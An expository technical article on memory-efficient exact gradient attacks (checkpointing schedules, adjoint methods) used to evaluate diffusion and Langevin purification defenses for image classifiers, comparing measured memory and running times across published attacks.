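# Memory-Efficient Exact Gradients for Attacking Defenses That Run for Many Steps

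## Defenses that run for many steps, and why their gradients exhaust memory

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. A very small, well-chosen change to the pixels can make the network return a wrong label, even though the picture looks the same to a person. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. One family of defenses runs the image through tens, hundreds or thousands of small update steps meant to remove the attacker's change, either before classifying the image or as part of classifying it.

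Researchers test a defense by attacking it. The strongest general-purpose attacks follow the gradient, meaning the derivative of the classifier's error with respect to every input pixel. If a defense runs for a thousand steps, computing this gradient requires differentiating through all of them. The usual software stores a record of what the defense computed at each step (the computation graph), and this record soon exceeds the memory of a graphics card. Many evaluators have therefore settled for approximate gradients that need less memory. A poor approximation usually weakens the attack, which makes the defense look more robust than it is.

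### The attack and how to score it

The attacks here are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the usual version, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full defense. If the defense draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw.

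The attacker's changes to an image are also limited in size. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel color photographs in ten classes, the common limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm. This means the attacker may change every color value in the image at once, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search inside that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. One update is

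$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_S\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss (a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about the true label $y$), $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of images within the limit, and $\Pi_S$ moves any value that has strayed outside $S$ back to its edge. The attacker starts at a random point in $S$ and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. The update uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so its overall size is irrelevant. What matters is whether it points the right way for each pixel.

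Mądry and colleagues tested this procedure by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture depends on the gradient being correct, which was a reasonable assumption for the ordinary networks they studied.

The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly after the attack. Any image that PGD breaks is shown to be vulnerable, but one that survives may still be broken by a stronger attack, so the score is an upper bound on the system's true robust accuracy. Two common refinements are APGD, which adapts the step size during the attack, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks built on APGD.

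Attacks on slow defenses take a lot of compute, so they are often evaluated on small samples. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measured robust accuracy on 512 images. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points, so a gap of one or two points between separately sampled evaluations means very little.

Randomized defenses need one more tool. If the defense draws fresh noise on every run, the gradient from a single run reflects that run's noise along with the defense's general behavior. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it out. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. At each gradient step they sampled several viewpoints, differentiated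 through each and averaged the results. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

For a randomized defense, random runs of the defense replace the viewpoints. Attacks commonly use twenty runs per gradient step.

Randomness also makes the score noisy. A borderline image can be misclassified on one run by chance rather than because of the attack. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, therefore define the defended classifier by its average output over many runs. They found images whose predicted label kept changing when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150.

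### What the defenses compute

Purification means passing an input through a generative model before classifying it. Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, first adds random noise to the incoming image, enough to mask the attacker's small change without hiding what the picture shows. It then runs the denoiser backward in time to produce a clean image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues prove that the added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together, but they also show that too much noise destroys the content. For CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit, they start denoising at 0.1 on a time scale from 0 to 1 and move in increments of 0.001, taking about 100 steps. For ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs,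 they start at 0.15, or about 150 steps. Every step runs a large network and draws new noise.

Langevin purification uses an energy function instead: a network $U$ that assigns low values to realistic images and high values to unrealistic ones. Each step moves the image slightly downhill in energy and then jostles it:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \tau z_k$$

with $\tau$ a step size and $z_k$ Gaussian noise. A long enough chain forgets where it started, the attacker's change included. The defense depends on the chain forgetting the perturbation well before it forgets that the picture was of a horse. This takes patience. Hill and colleagues got almost no protection from 100 steps or fewer, saw the benefit level off at around 2,000, and chose 1,500 as a compromise with running time.

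Some classifiers have the repetition built in. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces a stack of layers with an equation for how the internal state changes over time, and a numerical solver advances that state in small increments until it reaches the end. Nie and colleagues describe one such design, by Kang and colleagues in 2021, that trains the equation to have stable resting points, in the hope that a slightly altered input drifts to the same resting point as the original. Feedback classifiers aim for a similar effect by sending the output of later layers back to earlier ones, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds or until the state stops changing. These classifiers usually draw no noise, and they often update an internal state rather than an image.

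### The gradient as a product

All of these fit one notation. Let $x(0)$ be the image the attacker supplies and let the defense compute

$$x(k+1) = F_k\big(x(k), z(k)\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$$

where $z(k)$ is the noise drawn at step $k$ (absent if the defense is deterministic). The classifier $f$ then labels $x(K)$. Where the state is internal, the first step also includes the encoding of the image. Written out like this, as a single chain of all its steps, the defense is an unrolled defense. In effect it is a very deep network.

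The attacker wants the derivative of the loss with respect to $x(0)$. Hold the noise fixed at the values the defense drew, and write $J_k$ for the Jacobian of step $k$, the matrix recording how each output of $F_k$ responds to each component of $x(k)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(0)} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x(K)}\; J_{K-1}\, J_{K-2} \cdots J_1\, J_0 .$$

This product is the exact gradient, up to floating-point rounding. For a randomized defense, it is the exact gradient for one run, and EOT averages these gradients over several runs.

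Nobody builds these matrices. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so each Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries. At 256 by 256 pixels it has nearly 39 billion. Reverse-mode differentiation, the method behind ordinary backpropagation, gets around this by working from the left. It starts with the row vector $g_K = \partial L/\partial x(K)$ and computes

$$g_k = g_{k+1} J_k$$

for $k = K-1$ down to 0. Each line is a vector times a matrix, and software can obtain the result by passing the vector backward through the layers inside $F_k$, without ever forming $J_k$. The last vector, $g_0$, is the gradient that PGD needs.

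Suppose a layer computes $b = \sigma(a)$ for some nonlinear function $\sigma$. To carry the gradient vector backward through this layer, the software multiplies it by $\sigma'(a)$, so it needs $a$, the layer's input from the forward pass. Normalization and attention layers, which are common in denoising networks, also need values from the forward pass. A step that calls a hundred-layer network therefore produces a hundred layers' worth of intermediate values (activations) that the backward pass needs.

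The backward pass goes through the defense's steps in reverse, so it needs the activations from step 0 last, even though the defense computed them first. Unless activations are recomputed, each step's activations must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that step, so memory grows in proportion to $K$.

Langevin steps need extra memory because $F_k$ already contains a gradient. The Jacobian of $F_k$ is $I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x(k))$, which involves the second derivatives of the energy network, so the record of one step has to cover both a forward and a backward pass through that network.

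Forward-mode differentiation avoids storing activations by multiplying the same product of Jacobians from the right, computing derivatives as the defense runs. But it needs one pass for every input value, or 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 gradient, and PGD needs a hundred such gradients with twenty noise draws each.

### State memory and graph memory

Two different quantities go by the name of memory here, and they differ in size by a factor of thousands.

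The state is the array $x(k)$ that one step passes to the next. For a CIFAR-10 image, the state takes about 12 kilobytes in 32-bit precision. All the states of a 1,500-step Langevin run take 18 megabytes, or 37 with the noise included, which would fit in a phone's memory.

The graph contains everything inside a step that the backward pass needs. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran five consecutive denoising steps with a 2 GB diffusion model for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Storing everything needed to differentiate the model's training loss at the end took up to 25 GB. They wanted to protect people's photographs against misuse by image generators, but someone attacking a classifier has to apply the same chain rule to the same network.

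That works out to 4 to 5 GB per step. A state at this resolution takes about 0.8 MB, so for a single image, the graph of a step is over 5,000 times the size of the state that the step produces. At this rate, the graph for 100 steps needs 400 to 500 GB, while the 100 states fit in 80 MB.

Smaller networks also run out of memory, but after more steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured ordinary backpropagation through Langevin purification of one CIFAR-10 image on a 16 GB card. Memory use rose linearly with the number of steps, and the card could hold a run of 150 steps but not runs of 1,000 or 1,500. If nearly all of the memory went to the computation graph, each step used between 16 and 107 megabytes, while the state itself took 12 kilobytes.

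States take much less memory than graphs, so an attacker can compute exact gradients by keeping the states and discarding the graphs. Du and colleagues store every state and noise draw outside the graph, in ordinary computer memory. In the backward pass, they load one state at a time, rerun that step with its original noise, differentiate through it and discard its graph before moving on, so the GPU never holds more than one step's graph. This is a form of checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing, and the balance between the two depends on the storage schedule.

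The running time is still long. With 100 attack steps, 20 noise draws and 1,500 Langevin steps, attacking one image takes three million purification steps, not counting the backward passes. Du and colleagues report that each experiment on this defense took four and a half days for 510 images. Running out of memory is a worse problem than slowness because it prevents the attack from computing any gradient, while a slow attack eventually finishes.

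### How a poor gradient passes for robustness

For years, most evaluators of purification defenses did not use the exact gradient. Nie and colleagues observe that earlier purification researchers ran into the same memory growth, so they resorted to black-box attacks, which use no gradients from the system, or to approximate gradients. One approximation, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), runs the real defense forward but differentiates something simpler in its place. Another is to attack a surrogate process, a version of the defense with fewer steps.

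It is easy to see how this might inflate a score. Let $g$ be the exact gradient and $\hat g$ the approximation that PGD follows. For a small step $\alpha$, and away from the edge of the limit, the loss changes by about

$$\alpha \sum_j g_j\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_j) = \alpha\,\|g\|_1\,(2p - 1)$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$, and $p$ is the share of that sum belonging to pixels where the two gradients agree in sign. Perfect agreement gives the full gain. At $p = 0.6$ the attack makes a fifth of the progress it should, and at $p = 0.5$ it wanders. The images then stay correctly classified and the evaluator counts them as robust. Nothing in the output of the attack distinguishes this from a defense that really works.

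In gradient masking, a defense appears strong because the attacker has no useful gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist within the limit. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all claiming white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that follows from the defense's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They group the causes into gradients that don't exist or are numerically wrong, gradients that vary with the defense's random draws, and gradients that vanish or explode. They associate vanishing and exploding gradients with defenses that feed a network's output back in as its next input.

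PixelDefend, one of the seven, is an early example of this problem. It purified images with a generative model, and its designers dismissed end-to-end attacks because of vanishing gradients and the computation required to work through the unrolled defense. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA and eliminated most of the claimed robustness. They argue that security can't be assessed by artificially capping the attacker's computing power, and that a defense is no more robust because it takes ten times as long to attack. The memory of a single graphics card seems to be the same kind of cap.

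They offer five warning signs of masking:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a looser limit does not raise the attacker's success.

These checks take little effort and are worth running, but finding none of the signs does little to rule out gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize treating the checks as a sufficient test. They are mainly concerned with defenses that inject random noise.

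Even an exact gradient can be a bad guide, because a product of many Jacobians tends to shrink or grow exponentially. If every step scaled the vector by 0.99, then 100 steps would leave 37% of it and 1,500 steps would leave about three parts in ten million. Uniform shrinkage would do little harm to PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components. But real Jacobians shrink some directions much faster than others, so a few directions dominate the result and rounding errors can swamp the rest. Yang and colleagues list vanishing and exploding gradients, along with memory, as obstacles to differentiating through purification. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA is sometimes worth using even on a differentiable network, because the substitute gives a more useful direction. The exact gradient therefore need not yield the strongest attack in every case, but using it rules out gradient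 approximation as the reason an attack is weak.

Attackers sometimes have to approximate a gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds its values and has no useful derivative, so an attacker has to substitute something for it. Diffusion steps, and Langevin steps with a smooth energy network, do have derivatives, but evaluators have often approximated them because the computation graph would not fit in memory. In those cases the reported robustness may depend on the evaluator's hardware as much as on the defense. Attacking the same defense again, under the same limit, with the gradient of every step it ran would test whether the reported robustness depended on the approximation.

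## Checkpointing and its schedules

Checkpointing saves memory but takes more time, because the defense has to run its steps more than once. The extra time depends on how many states the attacker keeps. By 2000, numerical analysts had worked out the best trade-off for simulations in which a few states can fill a computer's memory, a much harder case than purifying small images.

### One gradient, step by step

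As before, the defense computes $x(k+1) = F_k(x(k), z(k))$ for $K$ steps, and the classifier then labels $x(K)$. An attacker who keeps every state gets one gradient as follows:

1. Switch gradient recording off and run all $K$ steps. Save each state $x(k)$, along with the noise $z(k)$ or the random seed that generates it.
2. Switch recording on, run the classifier on $x(K)$, and differentiate the loss with respect to $x(K)$ alone. This gives $g_K$. Free the classifier's graph.
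3. Starting with $k = K-1$, load $x(k)$ and $z(k)$ and run $F_k$ again with recording on. Memory now holds the graph of one step.
4. Multiply by the incoming gradient: $g_k = g_{k+1} J_k$.
5. Free the graph, lower $k$ by one and go back to 3. Stop at $g_0$, the gradient with respect to the image.

The multiplication needs a small trick, because differentiation software normally starts from a single number and $g_{k+1}$ is a vector. The attacker forms the number

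$$c = \sum_j g_{k+1,j}\, x_j(k+1)$$

treating the entries of $g_{k+1}$ as constants, and differentiates $c$ with respect to $x(k)$. The answer is $g_{k+1} J_k$. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, both write the step this way. Du and colleagues hand $g_{k+1}$ directly to the gradient function of PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, which comes to the same thing.

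DiffPure's initial noising is a weighted sum of the image and the noise, so backpropagating through it only multiplies the gradient by a positive constant. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so omitting the constant would not change its updates.

### Why the result is exact

The full graph of an unrolled defense is a chain of $K$ one-step graphs, and only the vector $g_{k+1}$ passes backward into step $k$. Ordinary backpropagation builds the whole chain before the backward pass starts, while checkpointing builds one one-step graph at a time. The graph of step $k$ depends only on $x(k)$, $z(k)$ and the network's weights, so rerunning the step with the same values gives the same graph and the same product $g_{k+1} J_k$. Since $g_K is correct, every earlier vector down to $g_0$ is also correct, and no step has been skipped or replaced with a simpler function.

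This assumes that the rerun reproduces the original step, which small software discrepancies can prevent. Du and colleagues compared their checkpointed gradients with ordinary ones and found that the two agreed to within about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$.

An attacker who stores every $x(k)$ can compute the right gradient even with fresh noise, because a Langevin step adds its noise at the end and the noise does not appear in the step's Jacobian. Kassis and colleagues note that the noise does not appear in the Jacobian for plain diffusion purification either, though it may in variants that use extra guidance. If the attacker stores only some of the states, recomputing the others requires the original noise, because new noise would lead to states the defense never visited.

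### DiffAttack and MEFA

Kang and colleagues say they were the first to use checkpointing against diffusion purification. They call their method segment-wise forwarding-backwarding, where a segment is one step of the process. They treat noising, like denoising, as a chain of small steps, so their algorithm goes back through the denoising steps and then the noising steps.

MEFA, the attack by Du and colleagues, uses the same recursion with a nearly identical central formula. Du and colleagues nevertheless deny that DiffAttack is a full-gradient attack, because it adds a second loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from their counterparts in the noising process, and because it computes gradients with the adjoint method against the continuous-time version of DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues also report that DiffAttack uses the adjoint method there.

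The second reason seems stronger because the adjoint method introduces numerical error. Adding a loss changes what the attack maximizes, but the gradient of the new objective can still be exact. So the segment-wise algorithm is exact as written, but some of the attack results published under the name DiffAttack did not come from it.

### Keeping every state

Each CIFAR-10 state takes 12,288 bytes, so a 100-step purification averaged over 20 random runs produces 2,000 states, or about 25 MB. With 1,500 Langevin steps and 20 runs, the states take about 370 MB. Saving the noise as well would double these totals, but the attacker can instead regenerate it from a seed, as Kassis and colleagues do. Even the doubled totals fit in a laptop's ordinary memory.

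The states still take relatively little memory when images are larger. At 256 by 256 pixels, 150 steps and 20 runs produce 2.4 GB of states. The graph of a single denoising step for one image takes more, 4 to 5 GB at the rate Yang and colleagues measured. Storing every state is therefore usually all the checkpointing an attacker needs against defenses that operate on images.

With this method, the graph memory stays constant however long the defense runs, but the list of states grows linearly with the number of steps. Attack papers often still describe the method's memory use as $O(1)$ in the number of steps. Kang and colleagues state that they leave the stored samples out of the count. Du and colleagues move the states to the computer's main memory, so the growth happens off the graphics card. Kassis and colleagues describe the memory use as linear in the number of steps and call it negligible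 next to the graph. For the Langevin defense that Du and colleagues attacked, one step's graph takes between 16 and 107 MB, and a run would need between 1,300 and 8,700 steps for its stored states to take up as much memory.

The constant part, which is the graph of one step multiplied by the number of images or random runs the card handles at once, can be large. On a 40 GB card, Kassis and colleagues could fit at most 128 purifications of a CIFAR-10 image at once, but only 8 of an ImageNet image. That allows at most 5 GB per ImageNet purification, in line with the figure from Yang and colleagues. An attacker with a smaller card can process the random runs one after another, or also checkpoint the layers of the denoising network within each step.

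### Segments of about √N steps

Checkpointing the layers of a network is what Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, had in mind. They cut a network of $n$ layers into $k$ equal segments, keep only the values at the boundaries, and rebuild one whole segment at a time during the backward pass. Memory then holds $k$ boundary values and the $n/k$ layers of the current segment:

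$$\frac{n}{k} + k$$

The sum is smallest at $k = \sqrt{n}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{n}$. Checkpointing adds one more forward pass. Chen and colleagues used a search that adapted the segments to layers of unequal size, and cut the memory for training a 1,000-layer image classifier from 48 GB to 7 GB.

The formula charges the same amount for a value at a boundary as for a layer inside a segment. That is fair for the layers of one network, but it goes badly wrong for the steps of a purification defense, where a boundary costs one state and the inside of a segment costs a graph for every step. Let a state take $a$ bytes and the graph of one step $G$ bytes. With segments of $\ell$ steps, memory is

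$$\frac{K}{\ell}\,a + \ell\, G, \qquad \text{smallest at } \ell = \sqrt{K a / G}.$$

If $a = G$, this gives the square-root rule. For a 1,500-step Langevin run on CIFAR-10, $G$ is at least 1,300 times $a$, so the best $\ell$ is about 1, which means keeping every state. An attacker who followed the square-root rule would use segments of 39 steps and hold 39 graphs at once. By the estimate above, those graphs would take between 0.6 and 4.2 GB, while storing all 1,500 states takes 18 MB.

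A second level of checkpointing fixes this. The attacker reruns a segment without recording, saves the states inside it, and then works backward through the segment one graph at a time. Memory falls to about $2\sqrt{K}$ states and a single graph, but most steps now run three times instead of twice. Chen and colleagues also consider applying the idea recursively. In the extreme case, which they did not expect many people to use, memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of layers. A network with 1,000 layers would need about 10 stored values, and the recomputation would take roughly 10 forward passes.

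### The binomial schedule

Dividing the run into equal segments wastes storage. As the backward pass moves toward the start, it frees the slots that held later states, and the attacker could reuse them to save more of the earlier ones. Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther found the schedule that does this with the fewest reruns and published it in 2000 with a program called Revolve.

Zhang and Constantinescu (2021), in *Optimal Checkpointing for Adjoint Multistage Time-Stepping Schemes*, give an example of a checkpointing schedule with 10 steps and room for 3 states. The forward run saves states 0, 4 and 7. The graph of the last step, from 9 to 10, is still in memory when the run ends, so that step needs no rerun. For the step from 8 to 9, the program restores state 7 and reruns two steps. For the step from 7 to 8, it restores state 7 again and reruns one. State 7 is then no longer needed,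 so its slot is free. The program goes back to state 4 and reruns three steps, saving state 5 in the free slot. It then reruns the step from 5 to 6 and the step from 4 to 5 once more each. The first four steps, with two slots now free, take another 7 reruns. The total is 15, compared with 9 if every state had been stored.

In general, $s$ slots and at most $r$ reruns of any step are enough for

$$\binom{s+r}{s}$$

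steps. Here $r$ counts every run of a step after the first forward pass, including the one that builds its graph. Stumm and Walther (2010), in *New Algorithms for Optimal Online Checkpointing*, define $r$ as the number of times a step runs, leaving out the run that prepares it for differentiation. The two conventions give the same numbers.

The binomial coefficient comes from the position of the second saved state. Everything after that state has $r$ reruns available but only $s-1$ slots, because the initial state occupies one. Everything before it gets all $s$ slots back, but the program first has to sweep through that stretch again, which leaves $r-1$ reruns. The two lengths add up by Pascal's rule:

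$$\binom{s+r}{s} = \binom{s+r-1}{s-1} + \binom{s+r-1}{s}$$

With $s = 3$ and $r = 2$ this is 10 = 6 + 4, which is why the example saves state 4.

Coverage grows quickly with $r$. Ten slots are enough for 11 steps at $r = 1$, 66 at $r = 2$, 286 at $r = 3$ and 1,001 at $r = 4$. With 320 slots and $r = 3$, Stumm and Walther reach more than 5.5 million steps. The total number of reruns for $N$ steps, using the smallest $r$ that covers them, is

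$$rN - \binom{s+r}{r-1}.$$

For a Langevin run of 1,500 steps, the options compare as follows.

| Schedule | States held | Step graphs held | Steps rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 1,500 | 1 | 1,499 |
| Segments of 39 steps, whole segment rebuilt at once | 39 | 39 | about 1,500 |
| Segments of 39 steps, one graph at a time | 77 | 1 | about 2,960 |
| Binomial, 54 slots | 54 | 1 | 2,944 |
| Binomial, 10 slots | 10 | 1 | 6,135 |

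With 54 slots, the binomial schedule needs less storage and slightly fewer reruns than the two-level segments. But on CIFAR-10, it saves less than 18 MB per run compared with keeping every state and nearly doubles the number of reruns, so few attackers would choose it.

Revolve also needs to know the number of steps in advance. DiffPure and Langevin purification use a fixed number of steps, but a solver with adaptive step sizes does not, and neither does a feedback classifier that runs until its state settles. Stumm and Walther give schedules for choosing which states to overwrite during the run. They prove that these schedules are optimal as long as $r = 2$ is enough, and optimal or very nearly so up to $r = 3$. With ten slots, those limits are 66 and 286 steps.

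### When states are large

The sparser schedules become useful when the list of states takes more memory than the graph of a single step and no longer fits in the memory available. This requires large states, steps that need little computation, or both. Stumm and Walther were thinking of three-dimensional flow simulations, where storing the full forward solution is usually impossible.

Among classifier defenses, those that update an internal state are the most likely to run out of memory for stored states. Suppose a feedback classifier carries a feature map of 256 channels at 56 by 56 positions, a size found in common ImageNet networks. Each state takes 3.2 MB, so the states for 64 images and 1,000 steps take about 205 GB. If each step consists of only a layer or two, its graph may be just a few times larger than its state. With ten slots, the states would take only 2 GB, but each step would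 be rerun about 3.6 times on average instead of once. The states could also be written to disk, if the disk is fast enough.

Many solvers for differential equations evaluate the equation several times within each step, and Zhang and Constantinescu consider whether to save those intermediate values as well. Doing so avoids one rerun for every step but the last, but makes each checkpoint larger. With space for 12 states, it is worthwhile for runs of up to 41 steps if a checkpoint holds one extra value, but only up to 13 steps if it holds two. Their count assumes that the derivative can be computed from the saved values alone. In a neural ODE, computing the derivative also requires the network's activations, so the attacker would still have to rerun the network at each saved value, which would reduce the advantage.

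### Measured memory

Kang and colleagues compared checkpointing with an earlier attack by Blau and colleagues, which kept the whole computation graph in memory and was therefore limited to short runs, such as 14 steps on CIFAR-10. They ran the comparison on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, using a GPU with 49 GB of memory.

| Denoising steps | Whole graph (MB) | Checkpointing (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,491 | 2,773 |
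| 10 | 23,735 | 2,731 |
| 20 | 38,771 | 2,819 |
| 30 | out of memory | 2,884 |
| 1,000 | out of memory | 3,941 |

Between 5 and 20 steps, the memory used by the whole graph grew by about 1.6 GB per step, or 100 MB per image. At that rate, DiffPure's 100 steps would need around 168 GB for the batch.

Memory in the checkpointing column is nearly flat, but the linear term is visible. From 30 to 1,000 steps, memory rose by 1,057 MB, or 1.1 MB per step. Sixteen states take 0.2 MB, and DiffAttack saves them for both the noising and denoising processes, which accounts for 0.4 MB of the increase per step. Saved noise or the software's bookkeeping may account for the rest. A run of 1,000 steps with checkpointing still used less than a third of the memory that 5 steps used without it.

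Du and colleagues found that GPU memory use for Langevin purification stayed constant up to 1,500 steps, ten times the longest run that ordinary backpropagation could handle on the same GPU. Running time was about double that of ordinary backpropagation at the lengths where they could measure both.

### Measured time, and what an operation count predicts

Checkpointing should take less than twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. Suppose the forward pass of a step takes 1 unit of time and its backward pass takes $b$. Ordinary backpropagation then takes $1 + b$ per step, and checkpointing with every state stored takes $2 + b$. Chen and colleagues report that the backward pass takes nearly twice as long as the forward pass when training a network, so $b$ is about 2 and the ratio is 4/3. This is close to their measured overhead of about 30%. An attacker needs the gradient with respect to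 the image, not the weights, which removes roughly half of the backward work, so $b$ is about 1 and the ratio is 3/2.

The count therefore implies a 33% to 50% longer running time. It would double only if the backward pass took no time. Du and colleagues attribute the doubling to recomputation, but recomputation can explain at most about half of the increase. The rest is probably overhead. They timed a single small image, which leaves most of a graphics card idle, so fixed overhead, such as launching each operation and moving states between memories, takes up a large share of the running time.

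By contrast, Kang and colleagues measured less overhead from checkpointing than an extra forward run should add. For 20 steps, one gradient took 1.80 seconds with the whole graph and 1.82 with checkpointing, and the two were just as close for shorter runs. They attribute this to the slow backward pass. But for one extra forward run to add only 1%, the backward pass would have to take about 90 times as long as the forward pass, which is not plausible for these networks. Something else must have slowed the whole-graph version, or the two timings did not cover the same work.

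Kassis and colleagues provide a third set of timings, measured on an A100 data-center GPU. Purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds, and computing one gradient, including the classifier, took about 17 seconds, or 3.2 times as long. The count predicts a factor between 3 and 4, but the measured factor fell as low as 2 for larger batches, so the count is only a rough guide.

Checkpointing could also help an attack that averages over many random runs finish sooner, despite the recomputation, because more runs fit in memory at once. In these timings, a batch of ten random runs took 17 seconds, the same as a single run, and a batch of 128 took 53 seconds. Running those 128 one by one would have taken 36 minutes. Without checkpointing, the whole graph of a 100-step run would take up 10 GB at the 100 MB per step that Kang and colleagues measured, so a 40 GB card would hold at most four runs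 at a time.

Complete evaluations are still slow. Du and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on four workstations, each with three 12 GB cards. One experiment on DiffPure took nine days, twice as long as one on the Langevin defense. On the same hardware, attacking DiffPure took 18 minutes per image with MEFA, 23 with the adjoint method and about 4 with a surrogate process that runs fewer steps. The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues adopted to save memory, was slower than MEFA's exact gradient, though Du and colleagues concede that larger batches would speed it up a little.

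## The adjoint method and its numerical error

Unlike checkpointing, which reruns the defense from saved states, the adjoint method computes the gradient without saving states. It starts from the defense's output and solves a second differential equation backward in time, whose final value is the gradient. Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure this way in 2022, so DiffPure's original robustness figures depend on how well the method works. The method is correct in continuous time, but on a computer the backward solve takes its own finite steps, so it gives the gradient of a slightly different process from the one the defense ran.

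### From backpropagation to a differential equation

Suppose a state $x(t)$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, t), \qquad 0 \le t \le T,$$

and the loss $L$ depends on the final state $x(T)$. Let the row vector $a(t) = \partial L/\partial x(t)$ record how a small change to the state at time $t$ would change the loss. This vector is the adjoint. Over a short interval $h$, the state moves to $x(t) + h f(x(t), t)$, plus terms of order $h^2$, so the chain rule gives

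$$a(t) = a(t+h)\left(I + h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right) + O(h^2).$$

This is the recursion $g_k = g_{k+1} J_k$ of ordinary backpropagation, with a Jacobian close to the identity. Subtracting $a(t+h)$, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero leaves

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The classifier supplies the final value, $a(T) = \partial L/\partial x(T)$. Solving backward from $T$ to 0 gives $a(0)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

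The Jacobian $\partial f/\partial x$ depends on the state, so the solver needs $x(t)$ at every time it visits during the backward pass. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) recomputes these states by starting from $x(T)$ and running the state's own equation backward alongside the adjoint, in a single call to the solver. Memory use does not grow with the number of steps, because the solver stores only the current state, the current adjoint and the graph of one evaluation of $f$.

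The backward solve can also be fairly quick. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues report that, for one trained network, it needed about 80% as many evaluations of $f$ as the forward solve. Early versions of their paper put the ratio at about half, until in 2026 Vanni and colleagues traced that figure to a logging bug.

### The stochastic version in DiffPure

DiffPure draws noise at every step, so it follows a stochastic differential equation. *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2020) extended the adjoint method to such equations. The backward solve has to reuse the noise from the forward run, which the method regenerates from a single random seed. This keeps memory constant but raises the running time for $N$ steps from order $N$ to order $N \log N$.

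Extending the adjoint method to noisy equations also required defining what it means to run one backward. Stochastic calculus has two conventions for integrating noise, named after Itô and Stratonovich. Flipping the signs and running the equation backward reconstructs the original path under the Stratonovich convention, but generally not under the Itô convention. The two conventions differ only if the strength of the noise depends on the state. In DiffPure it depends only on time, so the choice of convention doesn't matter.

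DiffPure's denoising equation is

$$dx = f_{\text{rev}}(x,t)\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w, \qquad f_{\text{rev}}(x,t) = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\big],$$

where $\beta(t)$ sets the noise level, $\bar w$ is the random path, and the network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Time runs downward, from the starting noise level $t^*$ to 0. Proposition 3.3 of Nie and colleagues pairs the image with the column vector $z(t)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $x(t)$, and solves both from 0 back up to $t^*$. The image follows its own equation with the replayed noise, and the gradient follows

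$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} z .$$

This equation has no noise term because the noise strength does not depend on the image. The solver starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient. It returns a reconstruction of the noisy image at $t^*$ and the gradient with respect to that image.

The printed proposition omits a minus sign in the equation for $z$ that both the chain rule and the algorithm of Li and colleagues require. The experiments used the adjoint solver from TorchSDE, a software library that Li and colleagues released, so the omission probably affected only the printed formula.

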